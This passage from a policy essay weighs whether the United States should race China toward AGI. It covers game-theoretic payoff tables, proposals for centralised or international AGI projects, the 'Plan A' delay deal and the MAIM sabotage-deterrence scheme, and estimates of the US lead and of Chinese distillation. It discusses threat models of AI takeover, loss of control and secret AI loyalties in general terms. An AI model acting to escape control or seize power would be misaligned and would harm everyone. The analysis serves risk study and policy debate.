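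A lead in AI might not be decisive. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even AGI couldn't reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear force or provide a perfect defence against one. Nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep important computers off the network. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country might need to be many generations of AI ahead, not one, and they doubt that today's companies could stop a determined state from stealing a model in the meantime. A report from RAND, an American research organisation, describes two views of whether an economic lead would last, a question that can't be settled until someone builds AGI. One view is that an early lead erodes as rivals copy and invest, and the main uncertainty is how quickly. The other is that AGI differs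 enough from earlier technologies for the leader to stay ahead for good.

If Fearon is right, racing is less worthwhile, but some of the critics' warnings are weaker too. China would have less reason to attack an American project that couldn't disarm it, and the wrong leader could do less harm. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that a government might attack because it thinks its rival is close to a decisive weapon, even if no such weapon is possible.

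### People can race without having a reason to

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. She imagines champions playing aggressive chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Similarly, companies and countries may be building AI as fast as they can when going fast isn't in their interest, even selfishly.

She also imagines several cities, each dragging a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can get theirs inside. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing other cities pull is not much of a reason to pull harder. This matters because people use the race to excuse imposing great risks on others and not trying to negotiate. Both excuses hold only if racing is the winning move, however many others are doing it.

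The Trojan horse comparison leaves out a danger that advocates of racing care about. The soldiers in a Trojan horse sack the city that let them in, but an AI that nobody controls could destroy every city, so a city that leaves its own horse outside is still in danger from its neighbours' horses. This is a good reason to try to stop the neighbours, but it justifies bringing in your own horse only if yours is much less likely to contain soldiers and would somehow protect you from the others.

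Whether racing is the winning move depends on how a country ranks the possible outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the advocates' ranking and change it in three steps. Higher numbers are better for the country concerned:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It alone holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
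| After doubting that AGI is decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top two rows are both prisoner's dilemmas. Whatever the other does, each country does better by racing, although both would prefer that neither raced. The long list of catastrophes therefore doesn't change the logic by itself. The logic changes only when racing alone stops being better than mutual restraint. In the bottom row, a country should hold back if it expects the other to, and race if it expects the other to race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman reach the same structure with different numbers: 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a race and 0 for being left behind.

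A country in a trust dilemma can be better off holding back even if it isn't certain that its rival will. With the numbers in the bottom row, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival holds back is above one in three. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, the threshold is one in nine, which is why they think even imperfect inspections could keep an agreement going. But all these numbers are illustrative, and changing them can move the threshold a lot. If racing alone were worth 4.5 instead of 3 in the bottom row, the ranking of outcomes would be the same, but a country would need to be more than two-thirds confident that its rival would hold back.

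It is also unclear how well inspections would work. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Fearon, place AI in an arms-control "dead zone", because its civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but think a superintelligence project would be different, because its giant data centres would stand out from ordinary civilian AI. That distinction is weaker when companies train the most capable models to sell them. Inspectors could find the data centre but would still have to work out what it was for. If better algorithms allow smaller or more scattered computers to do the job, inspectors might not find them at all.

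Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence as a second alternative to racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have proposed a standoff in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate through AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy a limited amount of time, but could escalate if cyberattacks stopped working and only missiles were left. They prefer negotiated limits with verification and penalties, and point out that the superpowers cooperated during the Cold War. That precedent shows that an agreement isn't hopeless, though the two governments might still not sign one in time.

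### Which replies hold

Somebody who thinks a superintelligence would be fairly easy to control has less reason to worry about racing. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States is about to build one and expects a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States doesn't build it, it expects a 20 percent chance that China will build one. If American leaders fear Chinese dominance as much as human extinction, they will build it.

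This conclusion changes easily. If China would also lose control one time in ten, anyone who thinks extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance should prefer not to build. The example also leaves out war. If building brought a separate 15 percent chance of a war as bad as either outcome, the total risk from building would be 23.5 percent, and holding back would be safer. But if the chance of losing control were 1 percent, the total would fall to about 16 percent, and building would again be the better choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a formal model, in which racing serves both states' interests when loss of control would do them little harm or when they are nearly level.

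So the reply partly works, but it doesn't remove the dangers of war or of a coup at home. It may even increase them, because an AI that reliably obeys its owner is a better weapon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that evidence against an AI takeover could be evidence for a higher risk of misuse.

People also reply that rivals will race regardless. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that states will race even if catastrophe is likely, because they regard defeat as worse. That prediction may be right. If a rival were certain to race, racing would be the better choice on both sets of numbers above, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to recommend it even then, since extinction might be worse than domination. But the reply works only if the rival is very likely to race whatever America does. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing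 to superintelligence now, and fear that America could provoke it into starting. Even against a determined rival, a leader that is far enough ahead may not need to race. Roussel and colleagues find cases in which the laggard races and the leader is still better off pausing.

The best reply is that a country can get a lead without hurrying. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that seeking a general technological advantage over China needn't involve a race to superintelligence. Most of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's points about haste don't apply to a country that slows its rival with chip controls and develops its own AI no faster than before.

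The objections to dominance still apply. China would have as much reason to fear a decisive American lead gained through export controls as one gained through faster research, and it might see the controls themselves as hostile. The people in charge of the American system would be just as powerful at home. So this reply supports a modest lead much better than the overwhelming one that some advocates want.

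The argument about war has little force between American companies, which won't attack each other's data centres to stop a rival from getting four months ahead. But the critics' points about haste apply more strongly to a careful company than to a country that relies on chip controls, because a company can't impose export controls on its competitors. It can guard its secrets and make its models harder to distil, but it usually has to build better models sooner to take or keep the lead.

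## The case for not betting on any leader

Some people would rather not back anyone because they don't know who will be ahead when AI becomes dangerous, and they doubt that anyone else knows. They could work on things that would help no matter who leads, which can be done without affecting the race. They could also try to keep any actor from getting so far ahead that everything depends on who leads. But that means changing who is ahead and by how much, which is hard to do without favouring somebody.

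### One Western project or several

In a December 2024 research note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought examined how merging the AGI projects of the United States and its allies would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. They updated the note in March 2025.

A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps by less than it seems. Teams inside one project can compete too, and governments could restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition also does some good, because rivals look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

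Merging American AI companies into a single project could lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. Pooling their chips might lengthen it, but a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might also centralise in response, and might be better at it, or it might try to slow the American project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. If a merger brought the American system forward by six months and the Chinese one by eight, a seven-month lead would shrink to five and both systems would arrive sooner. Even a longer lead might not produce a pause, because a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically harder to stop.

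It is uncertain whether merging AI projects into one would improve security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection, but it would also be a more tempting target, so spies would try harder and start earlier. A very large project might even have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have had. Hadshar and Davidson expect that a merger would protect model weights better against weaker thieves than against China, which is very capable and would have a stronger motive to steal them.

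They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. The project would also work more closely with the government than several companies would, so the two would be less able to check each other. These changes would make a coup easier.

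A well-designed project could reduce these dangers, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But competition forces companies to offer customers good terms, whereas a monopoly would offer them only while its policy lasted. Hadshar and Davidson therefore guess that centralising would do more harm than good. They are not confident in this guess, and their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

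They also doubt that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. A government that wants to be heavily involved can also hire contractors or form partnerships without merging the projects.

Hadshar and Davidson list seven ways in which their guess could be wrong:

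- Several projects might be unable to protect their models well enough, while one could.
- Regulation might fail to restrain competing Western companies.
- China might speed up less than America did, perhaps because it lacks chips, so that merging would lengthen the American lead after all.
- Somebody might find a reliable way for a single project to share its AI and prevent a coup.
- AI takeover, or the spread of world-ending technology, might be a bigger danger than concentrated power.
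- A very good single project might be achievable, or the achievable versions of several projects might be bad.
- Centralisation might be closer to inevitable than they think.

Their argument depends heavily on how they compare AI takeover with concentrated power. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates, and they haven't modelled the comparison. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, ranks the two dangers the other way round. It argues that humanity could probably survive misuse of AI and extreme concentrations of power, but not AI systems that permanently took power from people. Anyone who accepts that ranking should care less about who would run a merged project and more about whether merging makes a fatal mistake less likely.

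### Good and bad versions

Hadshar and Davidson's main claim is that the good and bad versions of a single AI project, or of several competing companies, differ more than the two arrangements do. A bad single project would be a monopoly in the hands of a few people with great influence over the government. A good one might only do the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as capable as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. With several companies, a bad version might have clumsy rules that waste safety researchers' time, while a good one might require companies to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

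The two good versions look similar because in both, a central body controls the most dangerous step and several companies sell the results. So somebody who doesn't know whether a merger will happen can still do useful work on that step, on security, or on ways to detect an AI with secret loyalties. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) has suggestions for a single merged project, some of which would also suit a separate company. One is to have a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage of development and is separate from the people who manage that risk. Another is to prepare detailed plans for responding to an internal power grab.

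This approach protects people against guessing wrong about the number of projects, but not against a bad government. As Forethought concedes, both good versions depend on the American government doing its job well, whether it runs one project or regulates several. Forethought's main claim is also a judgement rather than a measurement. Even if the gap between good and bad versions is enormous, people have a reason to work on it only if their work can close some of it.

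### What a single project does to everyone else

Hadshar and Davidson worry mainly about the consequences of a single project. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who commented on their drafts, has made a deliberately one-sided case that such a project would be objectionable even if it turned out well. He argues that a project that gains enough power to take over the world suddenly makes everyone else powerless. Even if they later approved of what it did, they would still live at its mercy, like slaves with a kind master. He contrasts this with persuading people to share your values or earning money by selling them things, which leave them free to refuse.

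In Cotton-Barratt's account of how power corrupts, most people behave decently partly because they depend on others with about as much power. A project that no longer depended on anyone else would escape that pressure, and the prospect of so much power would attract people who wanted it for themselves. Its leaders might then do terrible things while telling themselves they were making the world safer.

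If this is right, getting far ahead may itself turn a preferred leader into the wrong one, so choosing a better person or country at the start would help less than backers expect. Having several projects would reduce the problem because each would still have to deal with the others, though they could collude. Cotton-Barratt accepts that a single project might be unavoidable or the least bad choice, but thinks the people who decide to build one should understand what they are taking from everyone else. Cotton-Barratt would also trust them more if they had searched seriously for alternatives.

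### Stopping anyone from getting a decisive lead

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a monopoly on AGI that no single country would control. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. They would ban frontier training outside the project, giving the project time to pause during an intelligence explosion.

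Under the voting rules, the project would still have a leader, and everyone would know in advance that it was the United States. With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could take ordinary decisions alone, and nothing could pass without it. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what limits to put on its values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the allies could stop the United States from doing some things. The other eight founders would have 15 percent of the votes between them, bringing the founders' total to 67 percent, just over the two-thirds threshold. MacAskill even suggests that Americans might support the plan because it would entrench their country's dominance in AI.

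MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes leaving the question to a later international convention, so nobody would have to choose a leader today. Governments would agree in advance on a threshold that signals an approaching intelligence explosion, and a panel of experts would confirm when AI had crossed it. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and hold the convention. The threshold would have to come before one country had become far more powerful than the rest, but late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously. The plan works only if whoever leads at the threshold keeps America's promise to pause, and a month is very little time to negotiate a settlement for the whole world.

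**A deal between the United States and China.** In July 2026, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario published a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, sets out its four principles:

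1. The two countries ban rapid intelligence explosions.
2. Developers publish how they train their models.
3. Companies in several countries catch up with the frontier, so that nobody has a monopoly.
4. If the deal collapses, the countries destroy the computing power they have built since signing it.

America might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without bloodshed or a war. Each country would control its own companies and the others would check that it did, without a global regulator. Kokotajlo's team gives this plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent.

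While the deal held, many developers would be roughly level, so who led would matter less than under any international project. The danger is that the deal fails after computing power has built up. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 as when the pause began. By the plan's own estimate, every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so one that would have taken a year could take two weeks. The first country to cheat might then win before others had decided how to respond.

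Davidson also doubts that the victim would retaliate. In a nuclear standoff, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a country from enforcing the deal, because it would expect to lose its own data centres if it destroyed a cheat's. Plan A therefore makes who leads matter less if the deal holds, and possibly more if it breaks. Davidson suggests that countries start by freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly, which would leave less spare computing power for a cheat to use.

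**Threatened sabotage.** *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the superpowers can already stop one another from winning the AI race, a situation it calls *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. A country that saw a rival bidding for dominance would start with spying, then secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, then attack its data centres with cyber weapons and, if all else failed, with missiles. Burying the data centres to protect them would take years longer and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If both governments expect a bid for dominance to fail, neither has much reason to make one. To keep the standoff stable, they would tell each other what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections.

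Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to keep competing, by making their own chips and using AI in their armed forces. Under their scheme, a country may have a lead as long as it doesn't try to turn it into domination. Their example of a step worth stopping is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help.

*Refining MAIM*, an essay in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's series by individual authors, questions whether sabotage would do more than delay AI projects. Developers can return to an earlier copy of a damaged model, and even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In war games the essay describes, America and China often sabotage each other's projects while both keep making progress. If they slowed each other equally, the same country would stay ahead, and if one was much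 better at sabotage, it would become the leader. A country could also approach full automation in steps so small that none seemed to justify an attack. Rivals might not even notice these steps. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that another country's progress is harder to watch than the sabotage scheme assumes.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a threat can be useful without being certain to work, because it makes racing less attractive and pushes developers towards less dangerous methods. The threat also doesn't need an exact threshold. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken the grid down. Hendrycks and Khoja expect superintelligence to take months or years to arrive once AI research is fully automated,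 which would leave time to act. They add that countries would be tempted to sabotage a race to superintelligence whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. That is a good defence of planning for sabotage, but it makes MAIM a way of living with a dangerous rivalry, in which people would still care a great deal who was ahead.

### More projects, more chances of a fatal mistake

Critics of having several AI projects sometimes compare development to drawing balls from an urn, where each project draws once and one bad ball is enough to destroy humanity.

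Suppose four Western projects and one Chinese project each have a 5 percent chance of drawing a bad ball. The chance that at least one does is about 23 percent. If the four Western projects merge, that chance falls to about 10 percent, a larger improvement than most of the effects Hadshar and Davidson discuss. But if the merger alarms China, and both sides hurry until each has a 12 percent chance of drawing a bad ball, the chance that at least one does returns to about 23 percent.

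The sum also assumes that the draws are independent. Companies that use similar methods will probably make similar mistakes, so a fifth company adds less danger than the sum suggests. If their mistakes were identical, the number of companies wouldn't matter. People can also limit the draws without merging the companies, for instance by requiring every company to get approval before training a much more capable model. This needs a regulator that companies can't evade. If nobody can create one, the urn analogy is a strong argument for fewer projects, at least for people who think one bad AI would defeat all the good ones.

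Plan A instead lets more companies reach the frontier but stops them all short of superintelligence until somebody knows how to make it safe. As long as the limit holds, the extra companies can't build the most dangerous systems. If it fails, more companies than before will have the computing power to try.

### Leaving the lead to somebody worse

Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies have only a limited time to secure their lead. If so, refusing to take sides could waste their chance to win.

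But someone who works on safeguards for every leader doesn't have to give up that chance. An American can want America to lead and also want limits on what its leaders could do with AI. If safeguards would shrink the American lead by only 1 or 2 percent, as *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates, the objection to working on them is weak.

The worry that the wrong actor may end up ahead applies much more strongly to plans that make the race more even. America now has far more computing power than China, but under Plan A, America would have 35 percent of computing power in 2040, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent. Developers would also have published their algorithms. Davidson fears that if the deal then collapsed, China could win the ensuing race, and that its victory would probably produce a single global dictator. If both sides destroyed the new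 data centres, America would again have about ten times China's computing power, but China would keep what it had learned about algorithms and chips.

Even so, Davidson thinks Plan A would reduce the danger of an AI takeover much more than it would increase the danger of Chinese domination, and is sympathetic to it overall. Someone who thought takeover very unlikely could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo now favours a first step that would leave America less exposed, in which it would regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules. Kokotajlo expects China to slow down too, because much of its progress depends on American progress.

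Spreading AI among more countries doesn't guarantee that power will spread within them. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that AI could strengthen the Chinese party-state at home even if China never led the world. Plan A's rules on openness are meant to help by letting people see what values a company or government has built into its AI. Kokotajlo admits that this wouldn't be enough to stop a president determined to become a dictator.

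### When the international body is the wrong leader

An international project with a monopoly on AGI would itself be a leader, perhaps the most powerful in history. MacAskill gives two reasons to expect a coalition of democracies to behave better than one country. The first is that each member would fear the others and demand checks on them. The second is that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the typical leader in a group is less likely to want to be one than a single leader picked at random.

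The proposal also includes physical checks. The founders would each hold part of the encrypted model weights, and all of them could shut down the project's data centres. But MacAskill suspects that the United States would never accept this. Under the milder alternative, each founder would own a share of the chips and could destroy only its own. If the United States turned against the others, they could destroy their own chips but not the American ones, leaving the wrong leader with the only chips still working.

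MacAskill has also drafted a treaty to set up the project. It would be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A time limit is useful if members can still enforce it, but by then the project might have superintelligence. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it had that much power. MacAskill's note also lists concentration of power among its main reservations when comparing the project with well-regulated private companies, and MacAskill has become more hesitant about the idea since first writing the note.

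Another version of the note, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, compares the coalition with a UN-run project. The UN project would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but it would have to make more concessions to authoritarian governments and could get stuck in the Security Council. Leaving China out, however, could lead to the race or conflict that the project was supposed to prevent. MacAskill would invite China to join, but not as a founder, and Chinese leaders might see little difference between that and an American victory.

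## Does pushing the frontier widen the lead or pull rivals along?

Speeding up a preferred leader helps only if it keeps most of the lead it gains. If rivals copy each advance within a few months, everyone reaches dangerous AI sooner and the leader is hardly further ahead than before. How much rivals copy also matters to people who oppose racing, because rivals that depend on the leader's discoveries would struggle to overtake it if it paused.

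### How advances spread

The easiest thing for rivals to learn from a leader is that something works. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and said little about how it had trained them. DeepSeek released a competitor, R1, four months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because once one developer has shown that something is possible, others put serious effort into it. DeepSeek may have trained R1 with a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for its model o1, although the figure for o1 is a rough guess.

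Published papers, gossip and job changes spread the details. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But both sides learn this way. Large American companies read the academic literature and hire from smaller competitors, and mtslive says in *America First* that American developers now rely on several techniques that Chinese developers pioneered. If America fell behind, it could catch up by copying, at least while the new leader kept publishing.

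Even if a rival learned every secret of a new model on the day it came out, it might still need three months to train its own, and the leader would use those months to keep advancing. Epoch AI also points out that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu spend more on computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. They would have less need to experiment if they could copy what the leaders had learned.

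Rivals also need chips, and developers whom export controls cut off from advanced ones can smuggle them or rent them abroad. The White House says Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes smuggling as part of a Chinese strategy called "fast follow". Under this strategy, China would take about ten years to catch up in chipmaking, and until then would smuggle chips and copy American technology to keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five.

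Stealing a finished model's weights lets a rival skip the research and training. *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* predicts that if very powerful AI comes soon, American companies' security won't be good enough to stop China from stealing their models and algorithmic secrets. It also predicts that the United States would do the same if a Chinese company took the lead and kept its models private. If both predictions are right, the two countries will end up roughly level regardless of which is better at research. Parrack, who thinks the United States has room to slow down, calls a lead that others can take overnight "functionally illusory" and suggests using the extra time to improve security.

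### How far behind the followers are

The seven-month average gap between American and Chinese models comes from Epoch AI, which combines scores from many standard tests into one index. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and counts back to the last day when the best American model was no more than one point ahead of it. The gap has ranged from four months to fourteen. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

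Epoch AI separately compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two comparisons largely involve the same companies. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results. If an open model beats a closed one in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, Epoch counts the open model as having caught up.

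Government testers and outside analysts have made other estimates. Britain's AI Security Institute compared models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. McGuire gives an overall judgement, as does the writer Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. China Daily, a state-run newspaper, reports a percentage difference in performance in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) looks at where the gap may be heading.

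| Source | What it compares | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best closed and open models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Closed and open models, hacking only | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Closed and open models, hacking only | First half of 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
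| CFR | American and Chinese models | July 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
| China Daily | American and Chinese models | October 2026 | About 3 percent |
| Freedom Frequency | American and Chinese developers | November 2026 | 6 to 9 months |
| Ahmed | American and Chinese models | Outlook in November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, illustrates why these figures differ. Epoch AI gives K3 157.3 points on the index. An American model had first beaten that by more than a point on 5 March, so K3 was a little over four months behind. On Moonshot's published benchmarks, K3 looked about as good as the best American models, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 only 37 days before K3. scaling01 rejects that reading in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

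K3 did worse when the American and British governments tested its hacking skills. CAISI (2026), the American testing centre, found that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks based on flaws in browser software, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best models did so on 20 tasks on average. These tests were preliminary and covered only hacking. McGuire infers a gap of about six months from them.

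Public benchmarks may make followers look closer to the frontier than they are, because developers can train for tests they have seen. Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do relatively worse on private tests, and gleech suspects that Chinese models in particular cope less well with unfamiliar tasks. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 6.5 points higher on the index than DeepSeek V3.1, equivalent to more than five months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. But when CAISI tested the two models, it found only a modest improvement. AISI also found a larger gap on broader work than on its narrow hacking tasks. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) connects this with a wider weakness of open models, saying that they can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones.

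Unreleased models can hide part of the lead. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* puts the true gap at about six months, although release dates suggest two. It notes that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on Artificial Analysis' index. But Anthropic was already using a stronger model, Mythos, in-house in February, while Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 only a couple of weeks before releasing it.

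The size of a lead also depends on the unit used to measure it. K3 was about 3 percent below Fable 5 on Epoch's index, a small gap that represented more than four months of work. The number of months in turn depends on how fast the leader is improving. Since reasoning models arrived, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 before. A five-point gap is ten months at the old rate and just over four at the new one, so a lead measured in months can shrink even if the rival gets no closer in ability.

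The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Between July and mid-August, K3 remained China's best model on the index and Fable 5 remained America's, but the gap grew from a little over four months to more than five only because time had passed.

Four to six months is a fair estimate of America's lead in mid-2026, based on released models and mostly public tests. Analysts' November estimate of six to nine months is plausible after accounting for unreleased models and weaker performance on unfamiliar tasks. Neither estimate supports a current lead of a year or more, which Anthropic hopes America will have by 2028.

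### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

American companies worry most about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. They routinely distil their own models, but they object when competitors use fake accounts to distil them.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In October, the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, collected the allegations in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Anthropic says that four Chinese companies had at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 28.8 million of these to operators linked to Alibaba,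 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within a day.

SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified these numbers, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter. The numbers also don't measure how much each company learned. Alibaba's alleged total is more than eight times Moonshot's, but in August its best model was slightly behind Moonshot's K3 on Epoch's index. The counts cover different periods and leave out anything the companies took from OpenAI or Google.

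Developers don't need much data for distillation to help. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models. It says MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. From a few imperfect comparisons, Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation could let a developer reach similar abilities with several times less computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation made a developer's computing power go three times as far, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold.

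Distillation has limits. On a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a distilled model nearly as large scored 62.1 percent, and a very small one scored 33.8 percent. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model also has to learn by trial and error, and developers need their own computing power for that. McGuire agrees that distilling lets Chinese companies skip only part of the training process, although he thinks it is a significant part.

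Informed sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that an American official told Reuters Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

The public evidence can't settle how much of K3's ability came from training on Claude's answers. McGuire notes that K3 often introduces itself as Claude, which strongly suggests that Claude's writing was in its training data but doesn't show how much it contributed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* counts K3's poor hacking results as support for the distillation allegations. A model trained on another's answers might well look better on familiar tests than on hard new tasks, but so might a model whose developer had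 trained it for those tests without distilling anything.

The timing doesn't show how much distillation contributed either. By SCSP's reading of Epoch's chart, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. Most of the catching up happened more than a year before Anthropic's first disclosure in February 2026. Chinese companies may have been distilling earlier without anyone reporting it, but they also had good engineers and a long way to catch up. Distillation probably helps them a great deal, but any exact figure for its share would be a guess.

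### What copying does to the lead

Suppose an American company is seven months ahead of a Chinese rival, and extra money and staff would bring its progress forward by six months. If the rival copies a share *s* of that gain, the new lead is 7 + 6(1 − *s*) months, and the rival reaches every later stage 6*s* months sooner.

| Share copied (*s*) | New lead | Rival arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 months | 0 months |
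| 0.5 | 10 months | 3 months |
| 0.8 | 8.2 months | 4.8 months |
| 0.9 | 7.6 months | 5.4 months |
| 1 | 7 months | 6 months |

When the rival copies 80 percent of the gain, a push that speeds the leader up by six months lengthens its lead by only 1.2 months. If the leader would have reached the dangerous level in month 24 and the rival in month 31, they now get there in month 18 and just after month 26. The leader loses six months of safety work on weaker models and, if it spends its whole lead on safety work, gains 1.2 months on a dangerous one. So the push improves safety only if a month of work on the dangerous model is worth more than five months on weaker ones.

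Supporters of hurrying now and pausing later think late months are worth more, perhaps several times more. If rivals copy half the gain, a late month has to be worth only two early ones to justify hurrying, which is easy to believe. If they copy 90 percent, it has to be worth ten. If a push also frightened rivals into spending more, *s* could exceed 1 and the lead would shrink.

The share of an advance that the rival has copied also grows with time. At first the rival has copied none of it, and the lead is the full 13 months. The lead then falls towards 8.2 months as the rival works out what the leader did and trains its own model. A push just before the dangerous level could therefore give the leader a longer pause than the table shows, while rivals would have years to copy an equally large push made well in advance. This weakens a company's argument that it has to hurry today to be ahead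 in 2030.

None of this includes theft, which would wipe out the original seven months as well.

Nobody has measured *s*, but the spread of reasoning models suggests that it can be high for a major idea. On Epoch AI's published scores, the best Chinese model rose from 129 points in September 2024 to 157 in July 2026, or about 15 points a year. Chinese models therefore kept up with a frontier that was improving more than twice as fast as it had before OpenAI's discovery. But they had improved slightly faster in the year before, by about 16 points, when they were further behind and had more to copy. So we can't tell from the scores how much of the later gain came from this one idea and how much from ordinary catching up.

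A rival can also catch up quickly without copying. Claude Fable 5 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on the index 47 days after OpenAI released it. If a large training run takes about three months, Anthropic had almost certainly started training Fable before it saw GPT-5.5 Pro. Companies with similar staff, chips and ideas often make the same advance at about the same time. When they do, a push by one speeds up the others less than the short gap suggests, because they would have made the advance anyway.

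### Why leads may last longer now

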